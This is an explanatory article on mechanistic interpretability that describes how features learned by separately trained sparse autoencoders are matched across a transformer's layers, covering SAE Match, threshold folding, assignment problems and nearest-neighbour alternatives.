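# Tracking features across a transformer's layers by matching separately trained dictionaries

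## Why do features in different layers have to be matched at all?

Matching features across layers is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a neural network computes from its internal numbers. A language model such as GPT-2 or Gemma 2 passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long vector of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Nobody can read these vectors directly, so since about 2023 researchers have broken them down with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). These are small auxiliary networks that rewrite one layer's activations as a short list of recognisable features, such as "this word begins with S" or "this text mentions Einstein".

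Each SAE normally covers a single layer, so following a feature through the whole model requires a dozen or several dozen dictionaries. Nothing in them indicates which features correspond across layers, so the features have to be matched.

### One vector that every layer adds to

A transformer, the architecture behind practically all current language models, first turns each token (a word or word piece) into a vector, the embedding. A series of blocks follows. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described all of these parts as readers and writers of one running vector per token, the residual stream. An attention layer or MLP reads the stream through a linear projection, computes something,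 and adds its result back in. After block $L$ the stream is just a sum:

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $x_0$ is the embedding, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the attention layer and the MLP in block $k$. Each block only adds to the stream, so what it adds stays there until another block adds something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons do this cancelling, since their output weights point almost opposite to their input weights.

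The residual stream has few dimensions compared with the number of neurons that write to it. A typical MLP has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one.

### Features as directions

A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents. Attempts at a more precise definition have not gone well. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining a feature as any function of the input, which is far too broad, and then as any property a human can understand, which excludes whatever a network discovers before we do. They settled on properties for which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

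The working assumption is that each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$ in activation space, and that the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present. In $n$ dimensions, only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A network can use these to represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Because the directions aren't exactly perpendicular, the features interfere with each other, and one active feature makes others look slightly active.

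In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues (2022), a small network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it represented the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes an intermediate regime for features of equal importance, in which directions already overlap but the network still leaves some features out. How far toy results carry over to real language models is unclear, as the 2022 paper warned. But if superposition is even roughly right, the individual coordinates of the residual stream are the wrong place to look for features, and we need another tool to find their directions.

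### What an SAE learns

An SAE takes an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries and rewrites it in terms of $M$ learned units, its latents, where $M$ is usually much larger than $n$. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give the standard form:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder computes one number per latent, and the activation function $\sigma$ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the survivors. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the vector that this latent adds to the reconstruction, in proportion to its activation. The full set of latents is the dictionary. Training minimises

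$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

where the first term punishes bad reconstruction, $S$ punishes the use of many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. The number of latents active on a token, averaged over many tokens, is the L0.

Most SAEs use one of three activation functions. The original choice was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, combined with a penalty on the sum of the activations (L1). This penalty shrinks correct activations as well as spurious ones. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold $\theta$, setting encoder values below $\theta$ to zero and leaving values above it unchanged. This can remove weak spurious activations without shrinking real ones, and it allows the penalty to be based directly on the number of active latents (L0). TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so L0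 is $k$ and no penalty is needed. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used TopK to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4.

With the other two functions, training determines L0, which can vary a good deal. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024), which presents a matching method, used SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The SAEs all had about 16,000 latents, but L0 was 141 at layer 2 and 59 at layer 3.

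A latent is part of the SAE, while a feature is something in the network. Researchers hope that the two correspond one to one. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains how dictionary size alone can prevent this. With too few latents, some concepts are missing or several share a latent, and with too many, some latents duplicate one another or never fire. Even a latent that seems to represent a single concept may not be a basic unit. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first and found that a latent for "Einstein" split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

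### Why latent 500 at layer 10 has no link to latent 500 at layer 11

The order of the latents in an SAE is arbitrary. The reconstruction is a sum over latents, so swapping two of them, including their encoder rows, biases, thresholds and decoder columns, changes neither the output nor the loss. Since the loss doesn't favor any order, the one that training produces depends on the random initialization. Even two runs on the *same* layer would number their latents differently, and they wouldn't learn quite the same latents.

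Balagansky and colleagues tried pairing latents by index, without matching them first. The mean squared error between the paired weights was high for all the SAE's parameters.

Arbitrary numbering matters mainly because layers share features. A feature that stays in the residual stream for ten layers is part of the activations at all ten, so each of the ten SAEs needs a latent for it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example. Two features are present from layer $L$ on, the MLPs of layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into a third, and all three are still present at layer $L+4$. Separate SAEs represent this with 13 latents: five copies each of the first two features and three of the third. In a causal diagram of these latents, most arrows run from a feature to its own later copy, even though the example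 contains only three features and one computation.

Training an SAE at only one layer, as many studies do, would avoid the duplicates, but different layers hold different information. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev and colleagues, 2025) reports that latents in early layers tend to track low-level properties, such as which letters a word starts with, while later ones are more abstract and steer what the model does. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) plots two examples from Pythia-160M, a small research model. A feature for visual-media terms is strongest in the early layers and fades with depth, while one for expressions of time grows and peaks late. An SAE at any single layer would therefore capture at least one of these features where it is weak.

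### Why decoder directions are comparable, and when they are not

Comparing vectors from two different networks is usually meaningless because each network's coordinate system is arbitrary. Rotating a transformer's residual stream by any amount leaves the model's behavior unchanged, provided every matrix that touches the stream is rotated in the same way. Within a single model, the layers add their outputs into one shared space, so a rotation has to apply to all of them at once. If two decoder directions from layers 10 and 11 nearly coincide, they are therefore nearly the same vector in that space.

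Every layer uses the same coordinates, which makes matching by weights possible but doesn't guarantee that the network uses the same direction for the same feature at every layer. An MLP can read a feature along one direction and write it back along another. Lindsey and colleagues found that feature directions drift substantially with depth, though much less than chance would produce. If a feature changes direction quickly, comparing directions will make it look like one feature that stops and another that starts.

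Changes in the length of the residual stream also make features harder to compare across layers. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023), StefanHex and TurnTrout found that this length grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41 of GPT2-XL, or nearly a factor of five in total. Several other models showed similar growth, though in some the stream shrank over some of the layers. These changes affect the squared difference between two vectors but not their cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them. Balagansky and colleagues noticed that the thresholds of JumpReLU SAEs rise with the length of the stream, and used this to put different layers on a common scale, a step they call folding.

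The growth in the stream's length also affects what it means for a feature to disappear. StefanHex and TurnTrout's favoured explanation for the growth, which they offer as a guess, is that a transformer can easily make new features slightly larger but can't easily cancel an old one exactly, because each block receives the stream only after a normalisation step that hides its true length. If so, many old features are never deleted. They remain in the stream, but newer features outweigh them, and an SAE with a limited budget of active latents may stop representing them.

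Each attention head produces a result vector, and an output matrix maps the stacked results into the residual stream. An SAE trained on the stacked vector, before that matrix is applied, has decoder directions in a different space from the residual stream. These directions have to be mapped through the output matrix before they can be compared with directions in the residual stream.

### Five events in the life of a feature

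Suppose we measure the similarity between latents at two successive layers and call two latents counterparts when their similarity is above a cutoff. The comparison can then have five outcomes. The five words for these outcomes also describe events inside the network, so it is easy to confuse the two meanings.

| Event | Among the latents | In the network |
|---|---|---|
| Appearing | A later latent has no earlier counterpart | A block computes a property and writes it into the stream for the first time |
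| Persisting | An earlier and a later latent are each other's only counterpart | The property stays in the stream |
| Splitting | One earlier latent has several later counterparts | Later blocks distinguish cases that earlier ones treated alike |
| Merging | Several earlier latents share one later counterpart | Later blocks combine several properties into one |
| Vanishing | An earlier latent has no later counterpart | A block removes the property |

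Definitions like those in the middle column are common. Balcells and colleagues, in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024), say that a feature "appears" if it has no correspondent in the previous layer and "disappears" if it has none in the next. For one of their counts, they required a correlation of at least 0.95 between the two latents' activations. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), which follows latents through a model's training instead of its layers, accepts matches of 0.5 or higher. A pair with a similarity of 0.7 would count as the same feature under the 0.5 threshold, but as one feature disappearing and another appearing under the 0.95 threshold.

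"Splitting" has a second meaning. In most of the SAE literature, it refers to one latent becoming several when someone trains a larger dictionary on the *same* layer of the same network. Leask and colleagues recall a latent for base64 text (a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters) that became three in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

That kind of splitting can also be mistaken for splitting between layers. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, because a single "blue square" latent is sparser than "blue" and "square" together. If the first SAE were trained on layer 10 and the second on layer 11, matching would make "blue" appear to split into three latents, and "blue" and "square"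 appear to merge into one, even though the network had changed nothing between those layers.

A latent can also stop firing while the feature it seems to represent is still present. *A is for Absorption* (2024) examines a latent that seems to fire on every token beginning with S but doesn't fire on "short". Ablation, which means removing a latent's contribution and measuring what changes, showed that a different, more specific latent was carrying the "starts with S" information for that token, so the model was still using the feature. Conversely, if two features always occur together in the data, no method that learns only from reconstruction can reliably tell them apart, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. They may share one latent at one layer and have separate latents at the next, where they no longer always occur together.

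So a statement in the middle column is evidence for the one beside it, but how strong that evidence is depends on the dictionaries. Persistence seems the safest of the five inferences, because two separately trained SAEs are unlikely to learn nearly the same direction by accident. A missing counterpart has many possible explanations, most of which have little to do with the network.

### Match afterwards, or share from the start

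One family of methods trains the dictionaries separately and links them afterwards, by comparing the latents' weights, comparing the inputs on which they fire, or learning a map from one dictionary's activations to the next's. This takes little extra compute when the dictionaries already exist, as they do for every layer of Gemma 2, and it allows each SAE to be trained to fit its own layer as well as possible.

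The other family changes what the dictionary has to learn. The transcoder, its simplest relative, reads an MLP's input and predicts its output, so its latents describe a step of computation instead of a state. A crosscoder is a single dictionary that reconstructs the activations of several layers at once. Each latent has one activation per token but a separate decoder direction for every layer. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In crosscoders and CLTs, a single latent can represent a feature that persists across layers, so there need not be separate copies to match.

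Lindsey and colleagues accept that clustering the latents of separate SAEs could in theory achieve the same consolidation, but expect the randomness of SAE training to make it difficult in practice. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compares stages of a model's training, treats separately learned feature spaces as impossible to compare directly. That is too strong as a general claim, because direct comparison between layers does find some matches. However, a crosscoder for a model with $L$ layers takes about $L$ times as much computation to train as a set of single-layer SAEs with the same total number of latents.

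The two families can also differ in what counts as the same feature. Matching by decoder weights treats two latents as the same feature if their decoder vectors point in the same direction, whereas a crosscoder treats whatever fires on the same inputs as one feature, even if its direction is different at every layer.

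## How can latents be paired one to one from the weights alone?

Balagansky and colleagues' SAE Match pairs the latents of two dictionaries by comparing their weights, without running the language model on any text. It takes two SAEs with the same number of latents, one trained on the residual stream after layer A and the other after layer B, and returns a permutation that matches the latents at layer A one to one with those at layer B.

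Balagansky and colleagues, in the slides of a talk, state two assumptions behind pairing latents from the weights alone: most features stay in the residual stream as it passes through the model, and a feature that stays keeps the same direction from layer to layer. If both assumptions held exactly, layer B's dictionary would be a shuffled copy of layer A's, and matching would only have to undo the shuffle. Directions actually drift with depth, so the method should work best on neighbouring layers.

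### From squared distance to an assignment problem

Let $a_1, \dots, a_M$ be the decoder directions at layer A and $b_1, \dots, b_M$ those at layer B. A permutation $\pi$ pairs $a_i$ with $b_{\pi(i)}$. SAE Match looks for the permutation with the smallest total squared distance, which expands to

$$\sum_i \lVert a_i - b_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert a_i \rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert b_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2 - 2 \sum_i a_i \cdot b_{\pi(i)}$$

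The first sum on the right doesn't involve $\pi$. The second adds up the squared lengths of all of layer B's directions, and $\pi$ only changes the order of the terms. Only the last sum depends on $\pi$, so the permutation that minimizes the total distance also maximizes the total inner product.

This works only because every latent at layer B has exactly one partner. If several latents could share a partner, the second sum would count some lengths more than once and omit others, so its value would depend on the matching.

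This leaves an $M \times M$ table of inner products. The linear assignment problem is to choose exactly one entry from each row and each column so that their sum is as large as possible. For dictionaries of 16,384 latents, the table has 268 million entries, and the number of permutations has almost 62,000 digits, which is too many to try. Repeatedly taking the largest entry still available is fast, but it can miss the largest sum because choosing one good pair may leave only poor matches for the other latents.

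The best assignment can still be found exactly in polynomial time. *Model Merging* (2026), on ways of combining trained networks, gives the Hungarian algorithm as an example. Adding a constant to a whole row or column changes the total of every permutation by the same amount, so the best permutation stays the same. The algorithm keeps making such adjustments until the best permutation is easy to identify.

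Matching by weights comes from research on merging whole networks. The order of a network's hidden units is as arbitrary as that of an SAE's latents, so averaging two networks' weights position by position would mix unrelated units. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) reordered the units of one network to match the other before combining them. They matched units by activations or by weights, and matching by weights performed about as well and was orders of magnitude faster.

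Pairing the latents of two SAEs is a single assignment problem that can be solved exactly, because an SAE has only one set of latents and its input and output both use the fixed coordinates of the residual stream. Matching the units of two whole networks is much harder. Reordering the units of one layer also reorders the inputs of the next, so the permutations depend on one another. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best combination is NP-hard for networks of more than two layers, so an efficient exact algorithm probably doesn't exist. Their algorithm holds all the permutations but one fixed, solves an assignment problem for that one, and cycles through the layers until nothing improves.

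There is good reason to expect two networks trained on the same task to learn the same units. That expectation is weaker for SAE Match, because SAEs from successive layers reconstruct different vectors, the second set taken after a block of the model has changed the stream. The solver will return the best available permutation in either case, even if the two dictionaries have nothing in common.

### Folding the thresholds into the weights

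Decoder directions alone contain no information about how strongly a latent usually acts. The SAEs come from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) explains that training holds every decoder direction at length one and divides each layer's activations by a constant $C$ so that their mean squared length is one. After training, the thresholds are multiplied by $C$ so that the SAE can take raw activations. Since $C$ grows with the length of the residual stream, this rescaling explains at least part of why the thresholds do too.

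Folding moves this information from the thresholds into the weights:

$$W'_{\text{enc}} = \mathrm{diag}(1/\theta)\,W_{\text{enc}}, \quad b'_{\text{enc}} = b_{\text{enc}}/\theta, \quad W'_{\text{dec}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{diag}(\theta), \quad \theta' = 1$$

To see that the SAE's output stays the same, consider a single latent with encoder value $z_i$, threshold $\theta_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$. Before folding, it fires when $z_i > \theta_i$ and adds $z_i d_i$ to the reconstruction. After folding, its encoder value is $z_i/\theta_i$, which exceeds the new threshold of 1 in exactly the same cases. Its decoder vector is now $\theta_i d_i$, so it adds

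$$\frac{z_i}{\theta_i}\,\theta_i d_i = z_i d_i$$

just as before. The decoder bias doesn't change either, so the two versions agree on every input.

Any positive number in place of $\theta_i$ would also cancel, provided the threshold were rescaled to match. Using the threshold itself makes the folded decoder vector equal to what the latent adds when it only just fires, so comparing folded vectors compares latents by strength as well as direction.

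Folding can change a matching, as in this small example. Layer A has two latents with unit decoder directions at 0° (A1) and −20° (A2), and layer B has two at 25° (B1) and 35° (B2). The thresholds are 1 for A1 and B1, and 4 for A2 and B2. The inner product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, and folding multiplies it by both thresholds.

| Pair | Angle | Inner product, unfolded | Inner product, folded |
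|---|---|---|---|
| A1 with B1 | 25° | 0.906 | 0.906 |
| A2 with B2 | 55° | 0.574 | 9.177 |
| Total, in order | | 1.480 | 10.08 |
| A1 with B2 | 35° | 0.819 | 3.277 |
| A2 with B1 | 45° | 0.707 | 2.828 |
| Total, swapped | | 1.526 | 6.11 |

Without folding, the swapped pairs score higher than the original pairs, 1.526 to 1.480, even though swapping separates A1 and B1, the closest pair. With folding, the original pairs score higher, 10.08 to 6.11, because pairing the two strong latents counts sixteen times as much.

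The drawback is that A2 and B2 are 55° apart, the widest angle in the table. Folding gives strong latents more influence over the matching and tends to pair them with each other. Whether this improves the matching depends on how well features keep their relative strength from one layer to the next.

Now suppose the stream doubled in length between the layers, so that layer B's thresholds were 2 and 8. Every folded inner product would double, and so would both totals, leaving the best pairing unchanged. In general, multiplying all of a layer's thresholds by one number can't change a matching based on decoder weights. The growth of the stream affects every latent in a layer through the same constant $C$, which drops out, although Balagansky and colleagues explain folding as a way to account for this growth. Folding can change a decoder-only matching only through differences between the thresholds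 *within* a layer.

The growth can still matter in the version used for most experiments, which sums squared distances for both the encoder and the decoder. Folding divides encoder weights by the thresholds and multiplies decoder weights by them, so higher thresholds make the decoder contribute more to the sum and the encoder less.

That shift may itself help. When the researchers matched layers 19 and 20 using different parts of the SAE, decoder weights alone did about as well as encoder and decoder weights together, while encoder weights alone did badly. A plausible reason is that the decoder direction has to resemble the feature, but the encoder also has to avoid responding to other, overlapping features, and the set of overlapping features can change from layer to layer.

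### Do matched latents mean the same thing?

Balagansky and colleagues tested SAE Match mainly on the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, using one residual-stream SAE per layer. To judge whether matched latents had the same meaning, they used short descriptions of the latents written by GPT-4o and published on the website Neuronpedia. GPT-4o mini compared the descriptions of two matched latents and labelled the pair "same", "maybe" or "different". Each experiment used about 1,600 of these judgements, taken from 100 paths of matched latents across 16 layers.

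The judge saw only the descriptions, so a vague or mistaken description can lead it to misjudge a good match. The researchers acknowledge this problem. They also used the matching score, the probability that matched latents are active together, which doesn't depend on descriptions.

Folding did better on both the judge's labels and the matching score. The paper also reports that folded matching gives a lower squared error between folded weights, but this isn't evidence for folding, because folded matching selects the permutation that minimizes that error. However, in a later test in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, plain cosine similarity beat permutations both with and without folding.

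Between layers 19 and 20, pairs with a low error usually had related descriptions, and pairs with a high error usually didn't. In a low-error example from Balagansky and colleagues, a latent for sports players' statistics was matched to one for players' performance statistics. In a high-error example, a latent for grammatical structures was matched to one for historical events and timelines. Because the method must give every latent a partner, a high error is the only sign of a poor match.

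Anyone who wants to discard bad matches needs a separate error cutoff for each pair of layers. Folded weights grow with the thresholds, and the plotted errors cover a range about ten times as wide between layers 23 and 24 as between layers 11 and 12.

The judge labelled almost no pairs "same" before layer 10, after which the share rose. The matching score was also lower in the early layers but didn't fall to zero, so some of those matched latents fired together even though their descriptions disagreed.

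### How far can a match be followed?

There are two ways to match latents that are several layers apart. One can solve the assignment problem for the two distant layers directly, or one can match each layer to the next and chain the results. If latent 7 at layer 10 goes with latent 300 at layer 11, and latent 300 goes with latent 52 at layer 12, the chain pairs latent 7 with latent 52. In matrix form,

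$$P^{(A \to C)} \approx P^{(B \to C)}\,P^{(A \to B)}$$

Direct matching has trouble with a feature whose direction turns gradually. If the direction turned by 15° per layer, after five layers it would be 75° from where it started, although each single step would be easy to match. Chaining accumulates mistakes, because once a chain has moved to the wrong latent, correct matches afterwards follow the wrong feature. If each step were right 90% of the time and errors were independent, all five steps of a chain would be right only 59% of the time.

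Balagansky and colleagues matched each of layers 10, 12 and 20 to every later layer. They scored the judge's labels from 1 ("different") to 3 ("same") and averaged them. Similarity declined gradually and remained substantial for about five layers, though this figure depends on the dictionaries as well as the network. Chained permutations worked reasonably well over short distances, especially in later layers, but did worse than direct ones over longer distances.

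Cao, Do and Thai (2026) repeated the comparison in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* while testing their own method. They had a language model caption each latent from the tokens that activate it, then judge 100 sampled pairs five times. The percentages below are the share of pairs it labeled "similar".

| SAEs | Layers | Direct | Chained |
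|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 and 6 | 55.6% | – |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 and 11 | 22.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 0 and 11 | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 12 and 13 | 17.2% | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 12 and 25 | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 0 and 25 | 8.0% | 5.2% |

Direct matching did better in three of the four comparisons, which broadly supports the earlier result. But over six layers of GPT-2, even direct matching was right only about a fifth of the time. The low Gemma figures are a less fair test of SAE Match, because those SAEs were trained on MLP outputs. An MLP's output contains only what that MLP added, so we have much less reason to expect the same latents in the next MLP's output.

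### Skipping a layer with a permutation

Descriptions can be wrong, so Balagansky and colleagues also tested whether matched latents can stand in for one another inside the model. They encoded the residual stream after layer $t$, moved each activation to the position of the latent's partner, and decoded the result with the SAE of layer $t+1$:

$$f^{(t)} = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(t)} x^{(t)} + b_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}\big), \qquad \hat{x}^{(t+1)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(t+1)} P\, f^{(t)} + b_{\text{dec}}^{(t+1)}$$

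The model then continued from $\hat{x}^{(t+1)}$, without running the block that would normally have produced the state at layer $t+1$.

Folding expresses each activation as a multiple of its latent's threshold, so a latent at twice its threshold gives its partner an activation of twice the partner's threshold. If the residual stream grows between the two layers, the activations grow with it. Folding makes this correction even when it doesn't change which latents are paired.

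The test used 100 texts of up to 1,024 tokens from each of three collections: web pages, Wikipedia articles and code. One measure was the rise in cross-entropy loss, which shows how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. The other was explained variance, the share of the variation in the true state $x^{(t+1)}$ that the approximation captures. (The formula printed in the paper is for the unexplained share.)

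From layer 10 on, skipping a layer in this way raised the loss only slightly. The rise was smallest on web text, and on code, quality dropped at the last layer. The researchers also ran the test on Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta. A poster by Balagansky and colleagues presents the procedure as a way to create transcoders from a permutation, without training them.

A small rise in loss is weak evidence by itself, because a transformer can often lose one layer without much harm. It needs to be compared with the rise from a simpler replacement, which both encodes and decodes the stream with the SAE of layer $t$ and passes the result on as if it were the state at layer $t+1$. This also skips the block, but it keeps each latent's own decoder direction instead of using its partner's. Folded matching did worse than this simpler replacement in the early layers but eventually did as well in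 the later ones.

So the matching gave no clear advantage over assuming that the block had done nothing. The result still supports the matches in later layers, since thousands of wrong decoder directions would have ruined the reconstruction. But it isn't evidence that the permutation captures what the block computes. A permutation could hardly do so, because it only moves existing activations to new positions and can't combine two features into a third or activate a latent whose partner was inactive.

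In a variation, the researchers substituted the partner's direction only for pairs whose error was below a cutoff and left the other latents unchanged. Explained variance was generally higher with low-error pairs, which is further evidence that the error distinguishes good matches from forced ones.

### Why L0 has to be similar

How well the skipping test works also depends on how many latents are active (L0). Balagansky and colleagues took five SAEs with different L0 at each of layers 20 and 21. With matching, explained variance was highest at an L0 of about 70. Without matching, the replacements showed no similar peak in explained variance.

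Their explanation is that the SAE can't reconstruct the stream well with too few active latents, but with more than about 100, it becomes hard to match them all correctly, and each wrong match adds a vector that points the wrong way. The loss kept improving as L0 rose, even after explained variance began to fall. An L0 of 70 is therefore best only by explained variance, and for only one pair of layers.

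A *difference* in L0 between neighbouring SAEs causes a separate problem. Between layers 2 and 3, where L0 drops from 141 to 59, a permutation passes on more than twice as many activations as the decoder was trained to handle. The two dictionaries probably also divide the stream differently, so many latents at layer 2 have no real equivalent at layer 3.

Balagansky and colleagues think this is the main reason matching fails in the early layers. To check, they replaced the standard SAEs with others from Gemma Scope whose L0 was as similar as possible from layer to layer, and explained variance improved considerably. Part of the apparent large changes in features in the early layers was therefore due to the choice of SAEs.

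It can't be the whole explanation, because the large jumps in L0 end too soon. The standard SAEs have these values:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 102 | 108 | 141 | 59 | 125 | 68 | 70 | 69 | 71 | 73 | 77 |

From layer 5 onwards, L0 hardly changes and is close to the value that worked best at layers 20 and 21, yet "same" pairs became common only after layer 10. The researchers also suggest that early latents may respond to several unrelated things, which a one-line description can't capture. This explanation fits these middle layers better, and it would also explain why the matching score held up better than the judge's labels. The experiments don't rule out a third possibility, that features really change faster in this part of the model.

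The last SAE, at layer 25, has an L0 of 116, compared with 73 at layer 24. This jump might have contributed to the poor result for code at the last layer, although the paper doesn't test this.

### When there is no partner to find

A permutation cannot leave a latent unmatched. If a feature disappears after layer 10, its latent still gets a partner at layer 11. If one latent splits into three, at most one of the three can be its partner, and the others must be paired with different latents. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features clearly don't match one to one, and they suggest more sophisticated methods for future work.

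These forced pairs can also break up good ones, because the solver maximises the total over all pairs. In the two-latent example, unfolded matching split the closest pair, 25° apart, to avoid a pair 55° apart. If A2 had no counterpart at layer B, this would be a mistake, because A1 would lose its best match to improve a pair that should not exist.

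## What if a latent has several partners, or none?

A permutation can represent only one of the five events in the life of a feature, persistence. It also requires two dictionaries of the same size. If one layer has 16,384 latents and the next has 65,536, one-to-one matching leaves 49,152 of the later latents without a partner.

One way around both problems is to leave latents unpaired if they have no good enough match. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) does this when comparing SAEs of different sizes. It looks for the largest set of sufficiently similar pairs in which no latent appears twice. To represent splits and merges, however, a method has to let a latent appear in more than one pair.

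### Taking the most similar latent

Nearest-neighbour matching considers each latent separately. The predecessor of a later latent with decoder direction $b_j$ is the earlier latent whose direction $a_i$ has the highest cosine similarity with it:

$$\mathrm{pred}(j) = \arg\max_i \frac{a_i \cdot b_j}{\lVert a_i \rVert\, \lVert b_j \rVert}$$

Matching each latent to its nearest earlier latent doesn't require solving an assignment problem, and the dictionaries can differ in size. Folding makes no difference because cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length. In the two-latent example above, A1 is the nearest earlier latent to both B1 (25°) and B2 (35°), so it is the predecessor of both, and A2 has no successor.

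The search can also run forwards. B1 is the nearest later latent to both A1 (25°) and A2 (45°), so forward matching pairs both with B1 and leaves B2 without a predecessor. The same four vectors look like a split when matched backwards and a merge when matched forwards. Backward matching gives each later latent exactly one predecessor, so it can never show a merge within one dictionary. Similarly, forward matching can never show a split. Only A1 and B1 are each other's nearest neighbours, so only that pair appears in both results.

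*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, by Laptev and colleagues, matches features backwards through the layers to find where they came from.

Every latent has a nearest neighbour, however distant, so finding latents with no partner requires a cutoff. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a cosine similarity of 0.7 to decide whether a latent reappears in an SAE retrained from a different random seed. The same rule works between layers, but 0.7 is a convention, and Laptev and colleagues set thresholds separately for each layer.

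### Keeping the k best matches

Top-k matching keeps the $k$ most similar latents instead of one. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives an example of why this can help. The data contain the features "pet", "cat" and "dog", and every cat or dog is also a pet. A dictionary with two latents combines them into "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", while a dictionary with three can represent each separately.

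Suppose the two-latent dictionary belongs to one layer and the three-latent dictionary to the next. If the features' directions are perpendicular, the later "pet" latent has a cosine of 0.71 with both earlier latents. Nearest-neighbour matching picks one arbitrarily, while top-2 matching finds both. But top-2 matching also gives the later "cat" latent two predecessors, including "pet and dog", with which it has a cosine of zero. Like a permutation, a fixed $k$ forces every later latent to have matches, so a cutoff is needed to remove the bad ones.

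Merges make the cutoff hard to choose. A direction that mixes $m$ perpendicular directions equally has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{m}$ with each of them, which is 0.71 for two, 0.58 for three and 0.5 for four. With a cutoff of 0.7, an equal merge of two latents would only just match each of them, and an equal merge of three would match none of them.

### Writing the matches as a matrix

All of these methods produce a matrix $T$, with one column for each earlier latent and one row for each later latent. A nonzero entry $T_{ji}$ links earlier latent $i$ to later latent $j$. A split is a column with several nonzero entries, and a merge is a row with several. An empty column means a latent has vanished, and an empty row means one has appeared. A permutation matrix has exactly one 1 in every row and column, so it can't contain any of these patterns.

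Any such matrix can replace the permutation $P$ in the layer-skipping test of SAE Match, and so be used with two SAEs to predict the next layer. Laptev and colleagues used this to compare the explained variance of different choices of $T$ for the residual-stream SAEs of layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B. They tried permutations, nearest neighbours by decoder cosine, and weighted maps, which keep the $k$ largest products of the SAEs' weights as entries instead of replacing them with ones.

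Nearest neighbours did better than both the permutations and the weighted maps. A weighted top-2 map with folding also beat the permutation baseline. Folding helped when the researchers applied a map, but it had almost no effect on finding a permutation unless the matching also included the encoder bias.

Forward nearest-neighbour matching beats permutations partly because it lets several latents share a partner. The prediction replaces each active latent's decoder direction with its partner's. Nearest-neighbour matching always uses the closest direction in the later dictionary, while a permutation often has to use a more distant one because the closest is already matched to another latent. If the stream changes little between the two layers, nearest neighbours should therefore reconstruct it better, whether or not the additional matches are meaningful.

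The weighted maps may have done worse because similar latents overlap, which can make cosines the wrong weights for a sum. For example, an earlier latent might have cosines of 0.9 and 0.7 with its two nearest later latents. The nearest one alone reproduces 0.9 of the earlier latent's length along the earlier latent's direction. Adding both, weighted by their cosines, gives $0.9^2 + 0.7^2 = 1.3$ along that direction, which overshoots by 30%.

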